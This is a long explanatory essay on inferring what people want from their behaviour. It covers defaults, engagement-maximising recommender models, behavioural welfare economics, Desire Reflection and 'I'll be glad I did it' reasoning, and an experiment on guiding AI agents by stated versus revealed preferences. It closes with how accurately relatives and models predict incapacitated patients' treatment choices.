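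We can learn something about what the man wants if we make the modest assumption that a default adds a fixed pull b towards whatever the form proposes. Let Δ be how much more he values having the operation than not having it. He accepts the operation on the first form if Δ + b > 0, and goes without it on the second if Δ − b < 0. Both are true only when Δ lies between −b and b, so he doesn't feel strongly enough either way to overcome the default. We would need to know b to learn how strongly he does feel. We have also assumed that b isn't part of what he wants. If he takes the default to be his doctors' advice and wants to follow it, counting b as a bias is a mistake.

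### When more viewing means less benefit

The viewer who stayed up for five episodes raises the same difficulty, and the model by Kleinberg and colleagues lets us put numbers on it. Each episode is worth v̄ on average to his forward-looking part for as long as that part is interested, and costs W in time that he could have spent on something else. After each episode the forward-looking part is still interested with probability q. The impulsive part goes straight on to the next episode with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If he visits the service at all, the expected length of his session T and his expected net benefit S are:

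E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the episodes he watches while still interested. The second covers those he watches afterwards, each of which makes him worse off by W.

Let v̄ = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. He watches five episodes on average, for a net benefit of 5. If one service switches to more moreish series and raises p to 0.8, he watches nine episodes on average and his benefit falls to 1. If a rival service instead finds series that hold his interest for longer, raising q to 8/9 and leaving p at 0, he also watches nine episodes on average, but his benefit rises to 9. Both services could forecast the length of his sessions perfectly, but neither could tell from those forecasts whether his benefit was 1 or 9.

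If the first service raises p further, to 5/6, he watches ten episodes and gains nothing overall. Beyond that, he is better off staying away, and he quits because his forward-looking part decides whether to open the app. The service's designers would see viewing climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit. If more moreish series are also sufficiently better, viewing and benefit rise together for a while, and then benefit falls as viewing keeps rising.

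In this model, a viewer who keeps coming back must expect to gain from it, so the service can learn more from whether he returns or quits than from how long he stays each time. But this inference works only because the model specifies which part of him decides to visit and whose benefit counts. If we counted the impulsive part's preferences as his real ones, we would have to call going to bed early a mistake.

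### Prediction and inversion

A later paper, *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), is named for cases where the goal depends on a mental state that the behavioural data don't directly measure. It compares these cases to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to come back, and the commander needs physics, including how temperature and salinity affect the speed of sound in water, to turn that delay into a distance. Similarly, inferring a preference from a click requires a psychological theory of how preferences produce clicks.

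The main example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner loves Doritos and limits how many he eats by buying only small bags. Because he finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones, and then more of them. It has correctly predicted what he will eat. Recording more of his snacks would improve the prediction but would not reveal that he had wanted the small bags.

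The same problem affects models of experts. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model that perfectly predicted what a radiologist would write about each X-ray would reproduce the errors the radiologist makes when tired, but a hospital would want the radiologist's best judgement.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan. The news feed, which ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, placed posts by white users' Black friends lower than those by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it placed posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower than those by their Hindu friends. Yet when asked about particular posts, users said they wanted to see both groups' posts about equally. The ranking of possible new friends, whom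 users choose more deliberately, didn't show this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the news feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions. That seems likely, especially since time pressure increased the bias in a laboratory version. But they also have to assume that the survey answers were closer to what users wanted, and weren't just the answers that sounded better.

They advise platforms to collect several kinds of behaviour. A click is usually more automatic than reading an article to the end, so a platform can look for content where clicks and finished reads diverge. But even the most deliberate behaviour in the data may be partly automatic, so estimating fully deliberate behaviour requires a mathematical model of automatic choice. Platforms can also survey a small sample of users carefully, learn how their considered answers relate to their behaviour, and apply that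 pattern to everyone else.

A hospital could compare the forms that a small group of patients signed with what those patients chose after a careful explanation. The predictor's developers would learn which choices patients tend to keep after an explanation, but they would be assuming that the later choice is what the patient really wants.

### Doing without hidden wants

Perhaps we don't need to know what lies behind people's choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a measure of welfare based directly on choices. In their view, choices can guide a policymaker simply because they are choices, whether or not they reflect a deeper objective.

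They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as which option is the default, that may affect the choice but that the policymaker treats as irrelevant. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. The policymaker selects G, the set of choice situations that count as evidence of welfare. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation in G where both are available. Roughly, x is better for someone than y if that person never chooses y when x is on offer.

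Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never ranks x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that no other criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a choice the person made in G. If a patient takes whichever of two drugs is the default but turns down surgery on every form, P* ranks both drugs above surgery. The man who always takes the default sometimes chooses the operation and sometimes declines it, so P* ranks neither option above the other and gives his doctors no guidance on whether to operate.

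Bernheim and Rangel's remedy is to remove suspect situations from G, mainly those in which someone misperceived the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, and we don't conclude that they want to be hit. Evidence for removing a choice could come from a simple test of what the person knew, or from neuroscience. If the man never read the forms, his doctors could disregard both signatures. They couldn't settle the matter by asking him which signature to count, because his answer would be another choice, made under its own conditions. Someone would have to decide that this answer deserved more weight than the signatures, and asking him about that would raise the same problem again.

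When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia or brain injury, Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing them with the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. A patient preference predictor does something close to this. Using its forecast to replace choices that the patient can't make requires a further assumption about which similarities between people matter.

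Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that removing mistakes will always leave a preference behind. They criticize a wider practice they call preference purification, in which economists work out what someone would have chosen without lapses of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control, and treat that as what the person wants. They argue that this assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them. But economists who follow this practice don't explain how the inner agent's preferences arise.

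In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who first received a mug and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

To test whether better reasoning would reveal what a person wants, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by following it. So there may be no hidden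 preference for the cafeteria's manager to discover, however well she can predict what he will choose.

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a medical version of purification. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The physician would use the survey to estimate how far the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, then remove those distortions and choose by the preferences that remain. This is inversion with an explicit model, and it would give the physician an answer. But if the patient's attitude to losses was part of what mattered to them, the correction would remove some of the preference along with the bias.

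Infante and colleagues also doubt that the inner agent can be identified with slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it, so there is little reason to expect deliberate thinking to have its own complete set of preferences. If they are right, this would undermine the priority that the viewing model gives to the forward-looking part.

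Their criticism is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, whom they place close to the purifiers. Bernheim and Rangel don't claim that a consistent preference lies behind every choice, and they accept that there is no ranking where the remaining choices conflict. Other economists need a stronger defence. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers one based on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that purification in this sense needs no inner agent. But there can be more than one way to make attitudes consistent. Joe, for example, could always choose cake or always choose fruit.

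### Should people state their preferences or show them?

If choices don't settle what people want, we can ask them to put it into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares written instructions with observed choices as ways of telling an AI agent what someone prefers. In the experiment, 267 U.S. adults first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices in front of them, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They then made their own choices from 13 new, similar pairs. Their bonus was determined by a lottery from the experiment, possibly one picked by an agent, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

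Ellis and Huang asked the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict participants' new choices, giving one copy each participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's written instructions. Claude correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier choices, 71% from the instructions, and 65% with no information about the participant. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistent attitudes to risk. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices did about as well as Claude, at 75%.

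The instructions fell short mainly because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions from each participant's choices, a copy of Claude that followed them predicted 73% of the new choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. Choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. When participants had to hand their decisions to either the agent guided by their choices or the one guided by their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

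Ellis and Huang scored both agents against people's later choices, so the experiment shows which source better predicts choices, but not which comes closer to what people want when their words and choices disagree. A famous case is the economist Leonard Savage's response to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices designed by Maurice Allais. In the first, Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, which Savage defended. Infante and colleagues recount that he still felt drawn to his original answers, but sided with the theory after laying out the gambles differently.

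If Savage had written instructions for an agent, he might well have told it to follow expected utility theory. The agent would then have failed to predict at least one of his first answers. Ellis and Huang's measure would have counted that against the instructions, even though the instructions expressed what he wanted on reflection. In their experiment, participants whose choices showed more patterns of this kind were harder to predict. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for predictions from instructions and by 2.6 points for predictions from choices. These people may have had complicated preferences that they couldn't put into words, as Ellis and Huang suggest. Or some of them may have described a rule that, like Savage, they endorsed but didn't follow.

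### What any inference has to assume

To infer what the man who signs everything wants, an observer has to assume that he wants something definite and decide what his options are. If "the operation my doctors recommend" and "the operation I have to ask for" are different things to him, then his two signatures don't conflict. The observer also has to judge how far, and in which direction, his choices depart from his wants and, if his wants conflict, which of them counts. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies economists' methods by the premise they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some require that what is good for a person doesn't vary with context, and others treat the person's own choices as sovereign.

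Some of these assumptions are hardly controversial. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake. If we assume that patients don't systematically choose what they least want, we can rule out the anti-rational man in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share assumptions of this kind. The two researchers hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will let us infer the rest.

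The man's stated reasons help a great deal here. If he says he signs because his doctors know best, that supports the first row of the table, in which he wants to go along with the form. If he says he has always dreaded surgery but can't bring himself to argue, that supports the last row. But speaking is behaviour too, so the theorem also covers what he says, and a perfect predictor would forecast his explanation along with his signature. To use the explanation as evidence, his doctors have to assume that he knows why he signs and is telling the truth. People make that assumption in most conversations, and it is much easier to defend than the assumption that he wants whatever he signs for. It can still be wrong, since even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values.

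Richer data therefore reduce the reliance on assumptions, but they also create conflicts that someone has to settle. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the instructions and the choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The participants hadn't said which should take priority. A hospital's developers would face the same decision with a patient who had told her family she would never live on a machine but had then twice agreed to a ventilator.

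## Should a forecast of my future preferences guide me now?

A patient who tells her family that she would never live on a machine, and later agrees twice to a ventilator, may have changed her mind rather than contradicted herself. If she had foreseen the change, she would have had to ask how much her future preferences should count in her present decisions. Anyone thinking of having a child or joining the army faces the same question.

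Suppose a man has motor neurone disease that is gradually weakening his breathing muscles. He can still make his own decisions, and his doctors ask whether he will want a tracheostomy and a ventilator once he can't breathe unaided. He is inclined to refuse. A model trained on the records of people with the same illness forecasts that if he accepts, he will be glad of it a year later, and he believes the forecast.

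### Learning and changing

Philosophers first worked on this question for beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, on which a rational person's confidence in a claim equals the confidence she expects to have in it later. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or*, writes it as

Cr_t1(X) = E_t1(Cr_t2(X))

where Cr_t(X) is her credence, or degree of belief, in X at time t, and E_t1 is the average she expects at the earlier time, weighted by probability. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) gives the example of someone who is about to do an experiment. She knows that it will leave her with a credence of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but her credence now is 0.5. Whatever the result, 0.3 would have been closer to where she ends up, so it makes no sense for her to stay at 0.5. If the three results are equally likely, her credence should be 0.2.

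Arntzenius gives desires the same treatment. If Des_t(X) is how strongly a person wants X at time t, all things considered, then Desire Reflection requires that

Des_t1(X) = E_t1(Des_t2(X))

Desire Reflection is a version of what Arntzenius calls Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien". Under this maxim, a rational person won't make choices that she can already tell she will regret. Desire Reflection allows tastes to change. Someone may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She violates Desire Reflection only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that in the morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

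Suppose a test next week will show whether the man with motor neurone disease could speak while on the ventilator, and he thinks there is a 60% chance of good news. He would rate accepting at 10 after good news and 0 after bad news, and he rates refusing at 5 either way. By Desire Reflection, accepting should be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 to him today. He would do best to wait for the result, but if he had to choose now, he should accept.

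Arntzenius supports Desire Reflection with a story about a customer whose standing order is orange juice. Today she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead in two days' time, and tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to switch back. She ends up with the juice anyway and is 20 cents poorer. A customer who foresees this can leave the order alone, so the story doesn't prove much, and Arntzenius relies on a weaker principle. Weak Desire Reflection says only that taking in new evidence shouldn't by itself produce violations of Desire Reflection. If a friend started with your beliefs, shares your aims and has since learned something relevant, surely you should follow the friend's advice, even if the friend can't tell you what the new information is. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the same position as the friend. The blog post *Desire Reflection* argues that, where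 both principles are plausible, the one for beliefs entails the one for desires. If the man is certain that whatever he learns will make the ventilator worth 8 to him, it is worth 8 to him already.

Even the weak principle has a contested consequence. In Arntzenius's version of Newcomb's puzzle, Mary can take box A alone or both boxes. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected her to take A alone, and nothing otherwise. In evidential decision theory, an act's value depends on what it indicates about the outcome, so taking A alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. But Mary knows beforehand that once she has seen inside the boxes, she will rate taking both $1 higher, whatever she sees. Arntzenius counts that against evidential decision theory. Its defenders can answer that a friend who looked in the boxes would advise everyone to take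 both, and that people who follow this advice leave with less on average. The difficulty arises because Mary's choice is a sign of what is in box A. The man can accept the friend argument without settling that dispute, because his choice isn't a sign of whether he will be able to speak.

But the friend argument gives him no reason to defer to a self who simply wants something else. It also fails if the later self's judgement has got worse. Van Fraassen (1995) later noted that most of the critics' examples resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes Reflection as treating one's future selves as experts. Someone who foresees that his judgement will be impaired should not regard his future self that way.

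The man therefore needs to know what explains the forecast. If people on ventilators are glad because the machine turned out to be less uncomfortable than they feared, they have learned something he can use today. But if a year on the ventilator changed what they care about, their gladness is evidence of what he may come to value, and he needs a further reason to give it weight now. Derek Parfit thought that people who trace all reasons to desires could not explain why future reasons should matter now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now.

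### "I'll be glad I did it"

One evening the philosopher Elizabeth Harman had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, sets it beside three other cases:

- The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, are deciding whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people perceive speech. They predict that without it he will become a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character and friendships. They will love him as he is and be glad they declined, so they conclude that they should decline.
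- A fourteen-year-old predicts that if she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she did. She concludes that she should conceive.
- Someone who is lazy and likes to challenge authority is thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would make this person tougher and more respectful, and glad of the change. The conclusion is to join.

Harman excludes cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence, as with a drug that made people delighted with terrible choices. The reasoning in the remaining cases seems to depend on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts.

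Harman argues that a preference someone will reasonably hold later need not be reasonable for her now. A woman who had a child at fourteen can reasonably prefer that the child exists, because she loves the child, even if she accepts that her life would have gone much better had she waited. Before she conceived, she didn't have this reason, because there was no child for her to love. Whether a belief is correct depends on the truth, which is the same at both times, but what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become, which can change.

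The girl will also be glad if she waits, because she will love the child she has in her twenties. Her reasoning therefore supports both options. Harman gives a counterexample to the rule that she should choose whichever option she will be more glad of. A mother of four can barely support her family, and a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the fifth child if she had it, and only mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't.

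Harman still thinks that working on the paper was the right conclusion. She should work that evening because it would make things go better, and she would be glad for the same reason. Future gladness about a choice is usually evidence that the choice would make things go better. It stops being good evidence when the gladness would come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

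The philosopher Caspar Hare suggested a simpler diagnosis, that nobody can justify an act by a fact that depends on their doing it. Harman replies that this wouldn't explain every bad case if people can reasonably regret having done what was best, but she leaves open whether they can. A plainer problem is that Hare's rule would also condemn the reasoning about the paper, because Harman's being glad that she worked depends on her working.

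Philip Pettit objected that Harman's examples show only that the principle fails where love is involved. Harman answers that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted one. This seems too quick, because the example of the better-informed friend gives us a reason to believe one, Weak Desire Reflection. Harman also discusses a case from Parfit that doesn't involve love. On Thursday, a patient would choose a painful operation on Sunday over a more painful one on Saturday. He wakes on Sunday unable to remember the day before, and hopes he had the Saturday operation, because then it would be over. If his hope is reasonable, a preference that is reasonable on Sunday can be foolish on Thursday. But some philosophers call the hope irrational, and Harman defends it by arguing that Reflection for Desires fails, so the case can't also prove that it fails.

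Harman's argument applies to the man with motor neurone disease if, say, a grandchild is born during his year on the ventilator. His love for the child might make him glad he accepted the ventilator even if accepting had been a mistake, so his gladness would be poor evidence that he should accept. The chance to know a grandchild may still be an excellent reason to accept, but he can weigh that reason without the forecast.

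### Sour grapes

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to explain adaptive preferences. People form these preferences when they stop wanting something because it is out of reach, without noticing that this is why. Elster distinguished this from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country shouldn't start preferring the city merely because a flat there becomes available, whereas the fox might want the grapes again as soon as somebody lowered the branch.

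Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described severely malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until they learned from a government programme that it could be different. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they are doing, and proposed judging their situation by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be. The man's predicted gladness might be adaptive in a similar way, since once he depends on a ventilator he will have a strong motive to accept it. Sidgwick's worry about contentment with less also applies here.

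Elizabeth Barnes warned in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009) against dismissing disabled people's testimony on these grounds. If a deaf woman says she is glad to be deaf, we can call her preference adaptive only if we already assume that being deaf is worse, which is the question her testimony addresses. The man's present dread isn't neutral either, because he has never lived on a ventilator, and healthy people often misjudge what life with an illness is like.

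Harman thinks the deaf woman's gladness can be entirely reasonable, but that it doesn't show which life is better, because she could reasonably prefer to be who she is whether she was deaf or hearing. Harman separately assumes that it is worse to be deaf. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, disputes this assumption and thinks that Stevie's parents may be making the right decision for a bad reason. The fourteen-year-old is a counterexample to Reflection for Desires whatever one thinks about deafness.

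Howard offers a way to tell when later gladness is suspect. In a story told by the journalist A. J. Liebling, an old clown from the Fratellini family blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard argues that a father considering this can't rely on his son's later gratitude, because breaking the boy's legs is meant to close off other lives, and the gratitude may be the son's way of coping. Stevie's mother has much less reason to suspect his gladness, because she can reasonably believe that a deaf child who learns sign language has as wide a range of worthwhile lives open to him as a child with an implant, and that many of the hardships come from how other people treat deafness.

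This test is useful, but people who disagree about deafness will also disagree about whether deafness narrows a child's options. The test is also awkward to apply to the ventilator, because the ventilator would severely restrict the man's life but refusing it would end his life. So he can't discount his future gladness merely because the ventilator would leave him with fewer options than he has today.

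### Choosing for the person you will be

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that ordinary planning fails for some choices. Having a child, for example, may teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and may also change what she cares about most. If she can't know what being a parent will be like for her, she can't say how much she would value it, and so can't calculate whether it is worth choosing. Paul suggested that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

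Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is unimaginable in advance, and argues that even if it were, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what other people say about its value. But as the earlier paper pointed out, parents may treat being glad that their children exist as proof that having them was the best choice, which weakens their testimony. A forecasting model in effect pools such testimony, so it would have the same weakness. The man could learn from it that people like him were glad without getting any idea of what their lives were like. Paul was uneasy about people making such choices on statistics alone, because they would set aside their own point of view on how to live.

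Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) takes the change of values as given and asks how to combine them. Pettigrew's proposal is to take a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves value each option:

V(X) = w_past · u_past(X) + w_now · u_now(X) + w_future · u_future(X)

Here u is how much a self values the option and the weights w add up to 1. For the person considering the Army Reserves, the values might be these:

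| | Past self | Present self | Future self after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Stay out | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If each self has the same weight, joining scores 5 and staying out scores 6. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, joining scores 6.8 and staying out still scores 6. A good enough forecast could supply the 9 in the table but not the weights, which depend on how much a person owes to her past and future selves. Pettigrew thinks even past selves can have a claim, for instance if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self.

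The sum also requires every self to use the same scale. Arntzenius mentions, without taking a side, the view that a person's desires at different times have no common measure. If that view is right, we could record the soldier's 9 as 18, and joining would then win even with equal weights. Harman's mother of four raises another problem. If the future self's value reflects how intensely she would love a fifth child, the average may favour having one, although the whole family would be worse off.

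### Predicting a choice while making it

So far the man has used a forecast of how he will feel about his decision. Suppose the model also forecasts the decision itself, and gives a 70% chance that he will accept. Isaac Levi held that the man can't use this second forecast while he is deciding, a view known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Suppose a person prefers option a to option b, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she chooses a. She can guarantee a win by choosing a, so she should be willing to pay anything up to $1 for the bet. If we measure her beliefs by the bets she would accept, as many theorists do, she is certain that she will choose a. But then b is no longer a serious possibility for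 her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi concludes that such probabilities would be useless for making the choice, though he doesn't say that assigning them would be incoherent.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, uses the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. He rejects using bets to measure confidence, since a bet can affect the event it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Levi's argument also requires the diner to be certain that she will choose rationally. Hájek sees no reason why she should be, and adds that even then she might still have to work out which wine it is rational to choose. Even if she is sure she won't order the white, she is still able to order it.

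Hájek also points out that Levi's view conflicts with Reflection. This afternoon the diner may be 50% confident that she will have red. By Reflection, that should equal the credence she expects to have at seven o'clock. But at seven she will be deliberating, so on Levi's view she should have no credence at all. People also naturally update such probabilities partway through a decision. If someone is torn between jobs at two universities and the first raises its salary offer by $10,000, she will probably think she is more likely to take it, even if she hasn't made up her mind.

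Levi was responding to Rabinowicz's *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, which had already criticised Levi's arguments. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, trace some of the apparent disagreement to terminology and defend a core of the thesis. Hájek seems right that people can estimate what they will choose while they are still choosing. But Levi's point about usefulness holds in one respect, because a 70% chance that the man will accept is not in itself a reason for him to accept.

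In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova uses two cases adapted from Berislav Marušić to explain what is different about the chooser's position. One would-be marathon runner has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another always keeps hers but has a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the runners should view the number differently, because sticking to the training is up to the first runner and winning the lottery isn't up to the second. If the first runner treats her record like a lottery draw, she makes a factual mistake and may bring about her own failure. But she shouldn't ignore her record either. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit, for example, can arrange support and avoid trying during a stressful month.

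*Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) describes the difference as one between theoretical and deliberative questions. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something about herself. She answers a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making a decision. "Do I want the ventilator?" can be either. If the man treats it as theoretical, the model's forecast is evidence, along with his wife's opinion and what he said last year. If he treats it as deliberative, he has to decide by thinking about the ventilator, his family and the time he has left.

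Moran's chapter *The Image of Self-Knowledge* gives the example of someone who learns from an analyst that he has an unconscious resentment. He may fully believe the analyst, but that alone doesn't make the resentment conscious. He knows about it much as he might know about somebody else's. Similarly, a man who reads the model's output and says "apparently I want to refuse" has reported a finding about himself but hasn't yet given his doctors an answer.

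Moran doesn't think people should always take the deliberative approach. Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds himself near the gaming table. If the gambler treats his resolution as a fact about himself that will hold him back, he forgets that he has to keep to it, but he is also fooling himself if he thinks only about what he has decided and ignores his record. A person facing a hard choice needs to ask both what to do and what they are likely to do, and can use either question to avoid the other.

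### Deciding for someone else

A doctor can give the man the forecast as information. She might tell him that most people with his illness who accepted a ventilator were glad of it, explain why, and ask whether those reasons apply to him. He might answer that they were glad because they could go on working, which he doesn't want to do. If she instead wrote "accepts" in his notes because the model predicted a 70% chance that he would, she would be replacing his decision with a prediction of it. Moran quotes the philosopher Crispin Wright's remark that people's authority over their own minds is "not transferrable to others", so neither an accurate model nor a devoted relative acquires it.

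When people can't decide for themselves, others must decide for them. Gerald Dworkin wrote that parents who overrule a child are betting that the child will eventually see that the parents were right. John Rawls warned that approval can't justify a treatment that produced it. In his example, a psychiatrist's shock therapy would replace a patient's philosophical beliefs and leave the patient approving of the treatment. Howard thinks Rawls reaches this conclusion too quickly, because all our values have causes, and a child who hated piano lessons may grow up to value music for good reasons. The person's later reasons need to be good ones, regardless of how they came about.

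Howard therefore recommends comparing the person's likely attitudes in every relevant future. Other things being equal, a decision is justified if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. It is also justified if the person's gladness would be trustworthy after that decision but suspect after the alternative, so the clown's father should leave his son's legs alone. Stevie would reasonably be glad either way, so his parents must decide on other grounds.

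The comparison fails for the woman in intensive care if she would die without the tracheostomy. She may come to be glad of the operation if she has it and lives, but if she dies, there will be no later self to be glad or to regret anything. Anyone who relied only on forecasts of her future attitudes would therefore treat her whenever she was likely to adapt, however firmly she had rejected such a life beforehand. Her daughter also has to consider what her mother valued before the stroke. She can learn a good deal about that from the model and her own memories, but the decision will be the daughter's own, because she can't make up her mother's mind for her.

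## How accurately can relatives and models predict what patients would choose?

The daughter and the hospital's model both predict what the woman in intensive care would choose, since she can't say. In tests on people who can still answer for themselves, relatives predict about seven choices in ten correctly, and most of the models tested so far are about as accurate. But on many of the test questions, someone who knew nothing about the patient and always gave the most popular answer would have done as well or better.

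### Testing a prediction when the patient can't answer

Because an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, researchers ask people who still have capacity which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios where they can't decide for themselves. A relative separately predicts each participant's answers, and the score is the percentage of predictions that match. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes a typical scenario. In it, the participant has had a major stroke, has spent months in a coma on a breathing machine and is unlikely to wake up. The participant says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops.

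Models and relatives can be compared fairly because both can be scored on the same test. But the test measures only how well they predict a stated choice, not whether that choice is the right target for a patient who can no longer decide. The participants are also a selected group. For *Older patients and intensive care*, researchers interviewed older patients about life-sustaining measures and had to exclude about half because their cognitive function was no longer good enough to answer.

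### How often relatives are right

Most of this literature starts from a 2006 review of 16 studies, which found that surrogates predicted patients' choices with 68% accuracy. In those studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates gave 19,526 pairs of answers to 151 scenarios, more than nine in ten of which involved a treatment needed to keep the patient alive. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, covers scenarios in which the patient has cognitive impairment. It found a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%.

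The 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of how well older couples know each other's wishes, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". In several studies, physicians predicted patients' choices less accurately than relatives did.

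Two small studies in the dementia review, however, linked discussion to greater accuracy. Sulmasy's 1994 study of 50 pairs linked earlier discussion of the patient's preferences to a 29% increase in accuracy. In Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates were more accurate if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. The effect of a conversation may depend on what is discussed.

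Relatives may also be influenced by what they would want for themselves. Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with nearly 6,000 U.S. adults, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2026. Participants read about an 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden, severe illness, and said whether the patient's surrogate should choose life-sustaining treatment. According to Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), 39.8% recommended treatment when the patient had normal cognition, and 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Participants who wanted such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient.

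Participants recommended treatment much more often when an advance directive asked for it, but they did not always follow the directive. Pieters reports in *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* that, for patients with dementia, participants recommended life-sustaining treatment in 15.6% of scenarios with no directive and 41.0% of those with a directive requesting it. They therefore advised against treatment in most scenarios where a patient with dementia had asked for it in writing. For patients without dementia, the figures were 38.9% and 66.3%.

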